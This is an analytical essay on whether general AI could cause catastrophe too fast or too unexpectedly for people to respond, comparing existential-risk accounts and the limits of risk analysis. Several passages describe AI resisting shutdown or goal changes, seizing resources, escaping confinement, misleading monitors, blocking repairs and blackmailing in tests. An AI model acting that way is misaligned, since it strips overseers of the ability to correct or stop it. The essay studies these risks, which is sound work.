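# Sudden and Hard-to-Anticipate Catastrophic Risks from General AI

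## What the claim says and what its terms mean

A general AI is an AI system that can do most of the intellectual work people do, across many fields. Some researchers hold that such a system could damage human society abruptly and in ways that no risk analysis had listed. The claim that a harm could come too fast to stop is separate from the claim that it could come without anyone foreseeing it, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the other.

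### The terms

There is no agreed threshold at which an AI system becomes general. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with contributions from more than 100 experts, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks, which is stricter than requiring "most". It uses a separate term, "general-purpose AI", for existing systems, such as chatbots, that handle many sorts of task. For the claim about sudden harm, the exact threshold matters less than what happens after a system reaches it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) distinguishes between a system showing an ability, people putting it to work, and society changing as a result. People tend to blur these three when they talk of "reaching AGI", but they may happen on quite different timelines.

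Much of the worry concerns agents, AI systems that take a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction, for example by creating files, using websites or handing jobs to other agents. An agent is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. This can happen because the developers specified a goal that was a poor stand-in for the one they had in mind, or because the system learned a different goal from the one they specified. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent still went to the old spot.

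Catastrophic risk is the possibility of harm on the scale of whole societies. Existential risk is the narrower possibility of human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, whether through one abrupt event or many smaller harms that accumulate. Many catastrophes would not be existential, because societies can recover from them.

Loss of control is the slipperiest term of the lot. Roughly, it means that people can no longer correct, limit or stop an AI system, but writers set the bar at different heights:

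- The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes, speaks of people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- Bengio and colleagues ask for more. One or more systems must operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible.
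- *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) asks for less. Developers have lost control once they can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour, so an AI that is merely erratic, with no goals at all, would qualify.

A fourth definition, from *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026), treats control as people's ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, enough disruption can make people lose control even if no AI gains it. The paper concludes that AI far short of superintelligence (ability well beyond the human level) can already cause such losses. That seems right given how it defines control, but the definition also covers many failures that nobody would call catastrophic. The stricter wording of Bengio and colleagues fits the present claim better.

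Bengio and colleagues also distinguish active from passive loss of control. In the active form, AI systems evade or oppose human oversight. Loss of control is passive when people come to rely on AI for so many important decisions that they gradually lose control themselves. The active form requires a system that has the ability to undermine control, a propensity to use that ability, and a deployment that gives it the access and opportunity to do so.

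### How fast is sudden?

Five minutes is a long time for a computer and no time at all for a parliament, so "sudden" only makes sense as a comparison. Chin and colleagues supply the other half of it. They borrow from cybernetics, the study of feedback in machines and organisms, the idea that anyone in control runs a loop: sense what is going on, decide what to do, intervene, then sense again. Each stage takes time. A harm is sudden when it finishes before the loop does:

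$T_{harm} < T_{notice} + T_{decide} + T_{act}$

Here $T_{harm}$ runs from the start of the harmful process to the point where stopping it would no longer prevent most of the damage.

Under the inequality, whether a harm is sudden depends on how quickly someone can respond to it, not on a fixed number of seconds or years. The European Union's AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal in April 2021 to entry into force in August 2024, so a harm that only a new law could stop might unfold over two years and still be sudden. A trading firm that can shut off its own software in a second is in a far better position, even if the software causing the harm is the same. Chin and colleagues make a similar point about control in general, which they always treat as relative to who holds it and at what level.

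The right-hand side can also grow. Chin and colleagues list lagging indicators, decision-makers who freeze, and mistimed interventions among the ways a control loop fails. Concealment can also delay a response. If a system's outputs mislead the people monitoring it, they take longer to notice the harm while it continues at the same pace, so even a fairly slow process can become sudden in the sense used here.

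### Three grades of foresight

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest account of the other half of the claim. It sorts harmful events into three sets: those people have already observed, those they have imagined but not yet observed, and those nobody has imagined, labelled *solus Deus scit* ("God alone knows"). Events move between these sets in only one direction. Once somebody imagines an unimagined event, or it happens, it never returns to the unimagined set.

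The sorting matters because a risk analysis assigns probabilities to an event space, the full set of possible events under consideration. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight described cases where an analyst can list the possible events but cannot assign probabilities to them. Unimagined events pose a further problem because the analyst cannot list them.

An event counts as imagined only if someone has described it in enough detail. "AI does something terrible" is surely too vague, because it would leave no AI catastrophe unimagined. Carpenter and colleagues assume in their model that people record an imagined event in enough detail for someone to estimate its losses. This standard is demanding but useful, because a description that lets an insurer estimate a loss will usually let somebody else plan a defence.

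A harm can be sudden without being hard to anticipate. Carpenter and colleagues cite an exercise under the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program that asks insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta. The bomb contains 100 pounds of TNT and 15,000 curies of caesium-137 and goes off at eleven o'clock on a Tuesday morning. Such a blast would leave no time to respond, but insurers have already worked through the scenario in detail, including the wind direction, although no such attack has ever happened.

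The damage to the ozone layer was slow and unforeseen. Manufacturers sold chlorofluorocarbons for refrigerators and spray cans for about forty years before the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out, in 1974, that the gases could destroy ozone. Governments still had time to act, and did. Sea levels also rise slowly, over decades, but scientists can foresee the rise using models.

The US stock market crash of 6 May 2010 is a fair candidate for a harm that was both sudden and hard to anticipate. *Financial Black Swans Driven by Ultrafast Machine Ecology* describes how a spontaneous mix of human and machine trading produced an unprecedented event in just five minutes. "Unprecedented" is a weaker claim than "unimagined", though. People had worried about automated selling since the crash of 1987, but they had no account of this particular collapse. Clear examples of unimagined harms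 are hard to find even in hindsight, because someone has nearly always said something vaguely similar.

### The claim in four steps

With those terms in place the claim breaks into four steps, and a different kind of evidence bears on each.

1. **Capability could rise quickly.** AI systems might gain in months abilities that earlier trends had put years away. The evidence here consists of mathematical models of growth, the record of past AI progress, and experiments in which AI systems do AI research.
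2. **The effects could outrun the response.** This is the inequality above, applied to whole institutions. Real incidents bear on it, since investigators can reconstruct who noticed what and when. So do scenarios and war games, in which people play the officials who would have to decide.
3. **Some effects would be on nobody's list.** The evidence can only be indirect, because anyone who describes an unimagined event has just imagined it. Risk theory helps, as do the track records of forecasters and cases in which AI systems did things that their testers had not thought to look for.
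4. **People might be unable to reverse them.** Incidents show how recovery goes when it goes well. For anything worse there are mainly scenarios and war games.

One step does not necessarily lead to the next. A rapid rise in capability may not have rapid effects if people are slow to use the new systems, which is why the separate timelines in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* matter. Rapid effects can also occur without a rise in capability, as with the trading programs of 2010, which were far from general AI.

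All four steps together are no more probable than the least probable of them, but a catastrophe does not need all four. A harm that outruns the response and cannot be undone is just as deadly whether experts described it years ago or nobody thought of it. Doubting the step about foresight therefore removes the reason to think that preparation will aim at the wrong target, but it does little to weaken the case that a catastrophe could happen. Doubting that the harm would outrun the response or be irreversible weakens that case much more.

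*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) describes regaining control as "extremely costly or impossible", a phrase from the definition that Bengio and colleagues use, and builds its whole framework on the difference between the two cases. Plans, spare equipment and trained people can help if regaining control is still possible, but if it is impossible, everything depends on prevention. Even then, the result need not be extinction. The paper also covers futures in which people survive but have little influence indefinitely.

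Some sceptics whom Bengio and colleagues cite argue that AI systems will never develop the necessary capabilities, which would stop the argument at or near its first step. Others expect monitoring to identify and prevent dangerous behaviour, so in effect they expect the control loop to be quick enough.

### Turing and Good

In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments, Muehlhauser (2012) traces the fast version of the idea to Alan Turing in 1951. Turing thought that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". In this account, machines surpass us quickly, but no date is given for when they take control.

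I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, added a mechanism, which he outlined in 1959 and described more fully in 1965. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues describe the same loop in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, where machines that had made themselves smarter would spot further opportunities for improvement. Whether the loop speeds up or dies out depends on the mathematics of growth.

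Good added that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Quotations often leave out this condition, as the one in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good* does, and so make his hope seem unconditional. In other sentences from the same collection, Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century, and expected it to "transform society in an unimaginable way". He was wrong about the date. He may have meant "unimaginable" as a figure of speech, but taken literally it anticipates the third step of the claim by sixty years.

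### Is general AI a black swan?

Most discussion of unforeseen catastrophe borrows the term "black swan" from Nassim Taleb. It means an event that comes as a surprise, has an extreme effect, and looks predictable afterwards. Europeans believed that all swans were white until they came across black ones in Australia in 1697. Taleb also gives the example of a Christmas turkey, which grows more confident of its safety each day the farmer feeds it, until the farmer kills it.

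The legal scholar Noam Kolt (2024) applied the term "black swan" to AI, arguing that high-impact risks from AI are hard to predict because progress in AI is itself hard to predict, with new abilities appearing without warning. Kolt's examples of earlier black swans include the COVID-19 pandemic. This is an awkward example because epidemiologists had warned of a pandemic for years, and the same problem arises when the term is applied to AI.

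In *AGI as a Black Swan Event*, McAleese (2022) works out what would follow if general AI fitted Taleb's description of a black swan. Its date and effects would be hard to predict, the effects could be extreme, and past experience would be a poor guide. The first commenter on the essay objects that calling AGI a surprise seems wrong, because people have predicted it "for ages", "just not the exact shape or timing".

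The objection is correct about general AI as a class of event, and Turing and Good are enough to establish that. But the commenter makes a concession about the event's shape and timing, which are most of what anyone preparing for it would want to know. Good foresaw the class but put the date too early. Others have put dates too late. McAleese recalls that Wilbur Wright, two years before the first powered flight, thought it was fifty years away. McAleese's essay grants that AGI is a known unknown, but adds that the word covers many possible systems with different strengths, weaknesses and designs. By the standard that Carpenter and colleagues use, "somebody will build a general AI and it may be dangerous" is not an imagined event, because no one could estimate a loss from it.

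Part of the disagreement is about what "black swan" means. Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *A Black Swan Hypothesis*, say the field has no comprehensive definition. They argue that black swans can occur even in an unchanging environment, if people misjudge how likely an event is or how bad it would be. The standard view attributes them to a changing and unpredictable environment. *Position* (2025), a paper that urges AI safety researchers to adopt Taleb's later idea of "antifragility", defines black swans for systems that plan with an internal model of their environment. A black swan occurs when a plan that looks nearly optimal in the model has a very different value in the real environment. The paper argues that such failures are inevitable in complex AI systems.

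Both definitions treat surprise as a mismatch between a model and the world, so whether an event is a black swan depends on whose model is used. The farmer expected the event that was a black swan to the turkey. General AI would not be a black swan to Good, but it would be one to an insurer whose tables don't include it. The same person can also expect general AI to arrive without foreseeing the particular harm that follows, and the claim is about this case.

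Analysts can still assign probabilities to black swans. GreaterWrong's *Black Swans* points out that such events need not be improbable, and that anyone who takes them into account when making decisions is in effect assigning them a probability. An analyst can set aside five per cent, for example, for "something not on this list", but cannot divide that five per cent among particular defences. Advice differs on how to prepare instead. Taleb recommends building resilience and giving up on prediction. McAleese doubts that this works for AGI, and would rather imagine as wide a range of scenarios as possible, to turn unknown unknowns into known ones. Resilience requires that enough of society survives to recover, so McAleese's approach is better for harms that people could not reverse. Taleb's advice still holds for other harms, because no list of imagined scenarios will be complete.

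## How the claim compares with standard accounts of existential risk

The worry that AI could end or permanently spoil humanity's future goes back to Turing, Good and others. Eliezer Yudkowsky developed it in informal writing before the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it a systematic form, and another philosopher, Toby Ord, restated the case in 2020. Bostrom and Ord mainly describe the danger of a very capable system with the wrong goals, and the claim about sudden, unanticipated harm draws heavily on their work. More recently, other writers have argued that AI could do equally lasting damage without taking over, by wearing society down or by making people unnecessary.

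### What makes a risk existential

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) defines an existential risk as one where an adverse outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom reached this definition by grading risks on how many people they affect and how badly. A stolen car affects its owner and the thinning of the ozone layer affects everybody, but people can recover from both. An existential risk affects everybody and makes recovery impossible.

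A hypothetical case shows how high this bar is. Suppose banks on several continents use AI agents to screen transfers for fraud, and an update makes one supplier's agents reject a common, legitimate kind of payment. Agents at other banks treat the surge of failed transfers as an attack and start blocking payments too. Within an hour, most card payments have stopped. Shops close, wages don't arrive and hauliers can't buy fuel. By Bostrom's grading, this is global but endurable, like a world recession. It would become existential only if something else also went wrong, and the accounts differ mainly over what that is.

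*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) names four classes of existential risk. Humanity might go extinct early, or it might survive but stagnate, never getting close to the most that technology could achieve. It might also get there in a hopelessly flawed form, or get there in good shape and then ruin its prospects. One kind of stagnation is a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and the payment failure would belong here if it brought down everything else. But Bostrom argues that one would expect people to rebuild eventually, even after a nuclear war, so anyone who proposes a permanent collapse has to explain why they would not.

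The 2002 paper also sorted existential risks partly by how quickly they unfold, but its definition of existential risk did not require suddenness. "Bangs" are relatively sudden disasters that cause extinction. In "crunches", humanity survives but never develops further. In "shrieks", it attains only a narrow and mostly undesirable part of what was possible. In "whimpers", an advanced civilisation gradually and irreversibly loses the things people value. A badly programmed superintelligence that kills everyone is a bang. One that takes over and pursues faulty goals is a shriek, even if the takeover is quick.

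### A powerful system with the wrong goal

The argument that a superintelligence might do such things rests on two theses that Bostrom (2012) sets out in *The Superintelligent Will*. According to the orthogonality thesis, nearly any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with nearly any final goal. "Intelligence" here means skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. One of Bostrom's examples is a machine whose only aim is to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

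Bostrom argues that a sufficiently clever mind might realise that killing people to count sand is wrong and still not be moved. David Hume thought that beliefs cannot motivate anyone without some desire. Even if moral truths motivate everyone who fully understands them, a machine could be superb at planning and still lack whatever faculty that understanding requires. These arguments work, but they defend a modest thesis about which minds are possible, not about how likely developers are to build a dangerous one.

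According to the instrumental convergence thesis, some subgoals help with almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. An agent whose goal is to count sand, for example, has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, because it could not keep counting. It also has a reason to stop anyone from changing its goal, because a later version with a different goal would abandon the counting. In some cases, though, an agent might change its own goals, such as to win the trust of partners who can inspect them. Acquiring resources is another widely useful subgoal, since almost any project can use more of them.

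Bostrom presents convergence as a way to predict what a superintelligence would do when nobody knows its final goal, but the prediction covers only what the system would seek, not how it would get it. In an example from the 2002 paper, a superintelligence asked to solve a mathematical problem turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. An analyst who knew the thesis could have foreseen the demand for computing power, but would have found it much harder to foresee the particular machine in enough detail to plan against it.

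A system can seek resources and fail to get them, so the argument also needs a premise about the system's power. Quillette (2024) outlines Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) as arguing that an intelligence explosion happens rapidly, that the first superintelligence gains a "decisive strategic advantage", and that the default outcome is very likely doom. Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, reconstructs the argument more cautiously, treating an intelligence explosion as a serious possibility and catastrophe as a plausible default outcome of it. One premise in Betz's version is that even an early, "seed" superintelligence would have the cognitive and physical means to gain control of any resource on Earth, including people. This is a strong assumption, because if the system needed years of human cooperation to obtain the physical means, people would have years to notice.

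In this account, a single superintelligence would cause the payment failure deliberately. It might stop payments to distract the governments that could shut it down, or to divert money to itself. Engineers could otherwise fix the original fault in days, but the failure would last because the superintelligence would defeat each attempt at repair.

### Damage that accumulates

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two hypotheses. Under the decisive hypothesis, existential risk from superintelligence is the possibility of abrupt, large-scale events that cause extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential. Kasirzadeh quotes Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) as typical of this view, since Ord takes a catastrophe to be a "single decisive event rather than any combination of events" that is bad in total. Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions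 build up over time and weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes an unrecoverable collapse.

Kasirzadeh traces the causal path of each kind of risk with systems analysis, the study of how disturbances spread through connected parts. On the decisive path, one superintelligence causes the initial disturbance. Its connections to markets, factories and power grids spread the effects everywhere quickly, and nothing counteracts them. Each batch of computing power that a superintelligence acquires makes it better at acquiring the next, whereas when predators multiply, they run short of prey and their numbers fall again.

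On the accumulative path, many AI systems each disturb a particular group of institutions. These disturbances amplify one another, and society becomes less able to correct each new one. Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of pre-2025 jobs. Fakes have made rational public debate almost impossible, surveillance has eroded trust in governments, and the world economy has split into rival blocs. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits critical power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow the blackouts, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars while governments are too busy with domestic problems to coordinate.

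The payment failure could have a similar effect in that world, even without a superintelligence. After years of convincing fakes, customers don't believe the central bank's announcement that their deposits are safe. Each bloc accuses the other of sabotage and refuses to share the technical data that would reveal the faulty update. With more trust and cooperation, the same fault would have caused only a week of disruption.

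Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected than any earlier civilisation, as COVID-19 showed when a health crisis in one region disrupted economies everywhere. That explains how a collapse could become global, but it does not meet Bostrom's demand for a reason why people would not rebuild. COVID-19 is also an odd example, because societies recovered from it. Bostrom's own 2002 paper gives one possible reason: a primitive society might find that its predecessors had already used up the most accessible coal, oil and minerals.

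Another objection is that nobody could track so many small interacting harms. Kasirzadeh answers that this complexity is realistic and proposes monitoring systems to detect when society is nearing a threshold. Such systems would need considerable development, and Kasirzadeh leaves it to other work to determine where the thresholds lie.

### Influence that drains away

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe an existential risk that requires no abrupt event. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems have always needed people. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have much less reason to listen to its citizens than one funded by taxes on their work. In the United States, labour receives about 60 per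 cent of GDP and consumer spending amounts to around 70 per cent. If AI did the work instead, most of labour's share would by default stop going to workers, and firms would have less reason to make what workers want.

Nobody has to intend this outcome. A company that keeps people in charge of every decision loses business to one that doesn't. People stop training for jobs they expect machines to take, so employers need the machines more. Laws might protect people's place in the economy, but companies that profit from replacing workers can use some of that profit to influence lawmakers and public opinion. In the milder version of the outcome, people remain well off but decide less and less. In the harsher one, AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials, until people struggle to afford necessities.

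Labour's share has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century, which counts partly against the argument because earlier waves of automation provide no example of gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues respond that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to move into more complex ones, whereas AI may compete with people across nearly all cognitive work. This is a fair reply, but it means that gradual disempowerment depends on something close to general AI, much as Bostrom's argument does. Unlike in Bostrom's argument, the disempowerment can happen in small steps, without any coordinated attempt by AI systems to seize power.

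This scenario doesn't require a payment failure. If one happened, it would mostly show how much had already changed. Engineers might restore transfers between automated companies first, because most of the money moved there, and households might wait for weeks because no politician could change that priority.

People would have decades to respond to such a process, but it could still outpace their response, and so technically count as sudden, because it also weakens their ability to act. An emergency switch or a faster regulator would be of little use against it, which is a good practical reason to treat it separately from a harm that spreads in an hour.

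### Different dangers at different levels of ability

Some of the disagreement depends on how capable an AI each writer has in mind. In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, Turchin and Denkenberger sort catastrophes by the level of AI involved and the agent that causes them. The levels are narrow systems that cannot improve themselves, "young" AI that is slightly above human level and has begun to improve itself, and "mature" AI that has taken over the world. The agent could be, for example, a careless operator, a terrorist, the AI itself or several parties in an arms race. The level indicates roughly how long people have to prepare, and the agent indicates where to aim prevention.

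The main catastrophic risks differ by level of AI. Narrow AI might cause an accident in critical infrastructure or help terrorists make a pathogen. Young AI still has to fight for its survival, so it might kill people to gain power or create a catastrophe to escape confinement. Bostrom's best-known example, an AI that destroys humanity to make as many paperclips as possible, belongs to the mature level. Even later, an AI that runs the world might halt because of a technical glitch or an unresolved philosophical problem. Turchin and Denkenberger expect the danger to peak between the first self-improving AI and the moment when an AI, or a group of them, achieves global power.

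The payment failure could belong in more than one square. If simple screening agents cause it, it is an infrastructure accident, and the remedy is better programming or better-trained operators. But a young AI might cause an identical outage to cover its escape. During the first hour, bank staff would see the same rejected transfers in either case and would not know whether they had a bug or an adversary. They would therefore not know whether to restart the agents, which would fix a bug but may be what an adversary wants.

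A grid like this can also help people find risks that nobody has listed, because they can ask what might belong in an empty square. Turchin and Denkenberger say that theirs drew attention to several neglected risks, including bioterrorists' use of narrow AI. But analysts using a grid will find only risks that its two axes can describe. They write that AI could create many global risks, "most of which we can't currently imagine", and their list probably omits some of the most serious. (They left out a few others on purpose, to avoid giving terrorists ideas.) They infer the gaps from the large number of scenarios they found, which is weak evidence because a long list could equally mean that the search is nearly complete.

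### The accounts side by side

| Account | Speed | Cause | Is a single powerful system needed? | Warning | Room for unimagined events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account (Bostrom, Ord) | Usually abrupt, though slow forms count | A superintelligence with the wrong goal | Yes, in the main AI scenario | Perhaps very little | A catch-all entry |
| Accumulative risk (Kasirzadeh) | Slow decline, then rapid collapse | Many AI-related harms that reinforce one another | No | Visible decline, but no date for the collapse | Some, since the trigger could be almost anything |
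| Gradual disempowerment (Kulveit and colleagues) | Gradual throughout | Competition that replaces people with AI | No | Plenty, though economic growth may mask it | Some, since the argument concerns incentives rather than events |
| Classification by AI level (Turchin and Denkenberger) | Varies with the level | Anything from human error to a hostile AI | Only for some catastrophes | More time to prepare for the later levels | Admitted gaps in the list |
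| Sudden, unanticipated harm | Faster than people can respond | Misaligned goals, misuse or unexpected interactions | No | Little or none | Central to the claim |

All five rows leave some room for events that nobody has imagined. Only in the last does the argument depend on them.

### How sharp the contrast is

Kasirzadeh's two hypotheses are more similar than they look, because the accumulative path also ends with a trigger. In the paper's introduction, a "modest perturbation" is enough, but in the 2040 scenario the trigger is a simultaneous attack on power grids across three continents, which people living through it would experience as abrupt. Kasirzadeh compares such a transition to a glass that holds for a long time under growing pressure and then shatters.

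Both hypotheses fit on one scale. Let $S$ be the size of a shock and $R$ the largest shock from which a society can recover. A permanent collapse follows when

$S > R$

In the decisive case, $R$ is normal and the shock $S$ is enormous. In the accumulative case, $R$ falls for years until a shock that would once have done little lasting harm exceeds $R$. Many cases would lie in between, with a fairly large shock hitting a fairly weak society.

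The hypotheses differ in what happens if the trigger is removed. The decisive catastrophe doesn't happen without the superintelligence, but the accumulative one probably still happens a little later without the cyberattack, because such a fragile society will soon meet another shock. The two risks therefore call for different defences. Kasirzadeh recommends central control of advanced AI, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, for decisive risk, and a network of bodies that monitor particular sectors and share what they find for accumulative risk. A society that cannot tell where on the scale it stands would need both, and Kasirzadeh proposes combining them.

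Ord's "decisive event" is also less sudden than it sounds. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* collects other passages from *The Precipice*, in which Ord dates a slow catastrophe such as climate change to its point of no return, which may come long before most of the damage. Ord compares some catastrophes to parents' decision not to educate a child, which causes no immediate suffering but may determine the child's future. By that standard, gradual disempowerment also has a decisive moment, when people lose their last real chance to reverse it, though they might not notice it at the time. Kasirzadeh is right about the scenarios that have received the most attention, but reads too much suddenness into the word "decisive".

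People at the time also could not be sure that they had passed such a point. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers a seemingly permanent totalitarian regime that uses AI to take over the world. If an existential catastrophe is an event that actually destroys most of the future's value, people living just after the takeover cannot know whether they have witnessed one, because the regime might still fall. Greaves therefore explores definitions based on how much an event lowers the expected value of the future. All of these accounts rely on irreversibility, which people can only estimate.

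Another route to abrupt harm fits neither hypothesis neatly. Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026), in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, argue that general AI would amplify human intelligence and power along with human contradictions. Societies have survived inconsistent values and badly designed institutions partly because events moved slowly enough for people to correct mistakes. General AI would remove that margin of error, even if it were not hostile. In the payment example, a clerk used to provide this margin by telephoning another bank before blocking its transfers. The argument is plausible, but nobody can say how near the danger is without measuring the margin and how fast AI would shrink it.

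### What the claim adds and what it borrows

Standard accounts of existential risk already include unforeseen dangers. Bostrom's 2002 paper has an entry for "something unforeseen" under each of its four headings. Under "Bangs", which lists risks roughly from most to least probable, the entry comes seventh of eleven, ahead of natural disease and asteroid impacts. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* reports that Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe within a hundred years at about 1 in 10 from unaligned AI, 1 in 30 from unforeseen human-made risks and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. Taken at face value, these figures make unforeseen human-made risks about thirty times as likely as nuclear war to cause such a catastrophe, though Ord thinks each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low.

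Ord lists unaligned AI and unforeseen risks as separate items, whereas the claim is that AI could pose risks that people don't foresee. There is some reason to expect such risks more from AI than from volcanoes, because a system that plans better than people can find routes to its goal that they would have missed.

Sornette and colleagues give a reason to doubt that there are many such routes. Language models have used blackmail in simulated tests, which Sornette and colleagues attribute to patterns learned from human writing about bargaining, coercion and unequal power. If that is right, many dangerous strategies will be familiar ones carried out faster and on a larger scale, and a well-read analyst could list many of them in advance. That would weaken the case for unforeseeable harm from current training methods, but not the case for sudden harm.

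The limits on foresight matter because Bostrom relied on it in his 2002 paper on managing existential risk. He called for foresight and preventive action, even when expensive, because people cannot learn by trial and error from a disaster that leaves no survivors. But foresight also fails against a harm that nobody has imagined. In his 2013 paper, he added that when a calculation shows a tiny risk, the chance that the calculation is wrong can be larger than the calculated risk. The remaining option is protection that works whatever the cause. For example, a bank whose staff can stop its AI agents and restore yesterday's balances from an offline copy can recover from a faulty update without having predicted it. Limiting what an AI system can reach can also protect against unforeseen causes, as can deciding not to build it.

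The claim borrows most of what would turn an accident into a catastrophe from the standard account. The payment failure was sudden, and nobody at the banks had listed it as a risk, but it was still endurable. In the standard account, a misaligned goal explains why a system would keep doing harm after people objected, and a large advantage in power explains why their objections would fail. The claim also doesn't explain why recovery would be impossible. It has to take an explanation from Bostrom, in which an adversary blocks repairs, or from Kasirzadeh, in which society is too weak to make them. Bostrom's explanation requires an AI to gain enough power to resist everyone else, and Kasirzadeh's requires a reason why people would never rebuild.

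## Why ordinary risk analysis can miss such events

Banks employ risk managers to list possible failures, but in the payment example, nobody at the banks had listed the one that stopped people's cards from working. Risk managers use methods developed for technologies such as aircraft, reactors and medicines. These methods work well when people already know roughly what a failure looks like, but people often don't know this about AI.

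### List, estimate, add up

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) divides the usual procedure into five stages. An organisation decides how much risk it will accept, identifies what could go wrong, and estimates how likely and severe each event would be. It then compares these estimates with its limit and reduces any risk that exceeds it.

Engineers often identify possible events by applying guidewords such as "no", "more" and "less" to each part of a system. A team that did this for transfers between banks would soon identify "fewer payments accepted than intended". It would be much less likely to think of agents at other banks mistaking the failed transfers for an attack, because that depends on how several suppliers' products react to one another. Ziosi and colleagues give this kind of interaction as one reason why techniques designed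 for bounded, predictable systems work less well for general-purpose AI.

Regulators can set very precise limits on risk. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of at most 1 in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Such limits are useful only if someone can estimate the actual probability.

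Insurers combine frequency and severity in a formula called a compound Poisson process, which Carpenter and colleagues take as their starting point:

$X(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{N(t)} Z_i$

Here $X(t)$ is the total loss over $t$ years, $N(t)$ is the number of harmful events in that time, and $Z_i$ is the loss from the $i$-th event. "Poisson" means that events happen independently at a steady average rate $\lambda$. If the average loss per event is $\xi$, the expected total loss is $\lambda \xi t$. An event that happens once in ten years on average and costs $1 billion therefore has an expected cost of $100 million a year.

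Estimating either $\lambda$ or $\xi$ requires some idea of what the event is. Regulators may not know how often a new drug will damage the liver, but they know what liver damage looks like and how to test for it. Carpenter and colleagues point out that medicine took more than a century to develop the vocabulary, diagnostic tests and reporting systems used to count such harms.

### What past losses leave out

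Analysts who cannot list everything that could happen with AI are tempted to rely on what has gone wrong before. Carpenter and colleagues call this the "Lucretius problem", Taleb's name for assuming that the worst event on record is the worst that can happen.

Some invented numbers show how large the error can be.

| Kind of event | Events per year | Loss per event | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
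| Observed | 0.1 | $1 billion | $0.1 billion |
| Imagined but not yet observed | 0.01 | $100 billion | $1 billion |
| Unimagined | blank | blank | blank |

An analyst who relies on history alone would estimate expected losses at $0.1 billion a year. The two rows with numbers add up to $1.1 billion, so that estimate is too low by a factor of eleven, even without counting the blank row.

This analyst may also have no reason to suspect a mistake. If an event happens once a century on average, the chance of thirty years without one is $e^{-0.3}$, or about 74 per cent. Thirty years without the event would look like a good safety record, but that is the most likely outcome even at this level of risk.

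The error in the spread of losses is even larger than the error in the average. If every event costs the amount in the table, the standard deviation of annual losses is about $0.3 billion for observed events alone and about $10 billion with the imagined events included. A single catastrophic event would bankrupt an insurer that set its reserves by the smaller figure.

Hardly anyone relies on history quite so strictly. Carpenter and colleagues allow for an analyst who never writes scenarios but still picks up a share $\pi$ of each imagined risk, perhaps from the news. The resulting error is

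$(\pi - 1)\lambda\xi$

With $\pi = 0.4$, this analyst misses $0.6 billion of the $1 billion in the middle row and gets a total of $0.5 billion, still less than half of what the table shows. The formula has no term for unimagined events, because even an analyst who writes scenarios can't foresee them. It therefore measures how far one analyst's estimate falls short of a better-informed analyst's, and both estimates may be far from the true figure.

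Ziosi and colleagues note that databases of AI incidents depend largely on voluntary reports, so they over-represent incidents that attracted publicity. Stricter reporting rules could correct that bias, but the databases would still cover only incidents that have already happened.

### Writing disasters for underwriters

As a remedy, Carpenter and colleagues propose deliberately filling in more of the middle row, a process they call "dark speculation". An agency, which could be a company, a charity or a government body, writes a detailed account of a catastrophe that has never happened. Insurance underwriters then estimate its probability and cost, while keeping track of real events. The agency combines the estimates, publishes them and writes another scenario.

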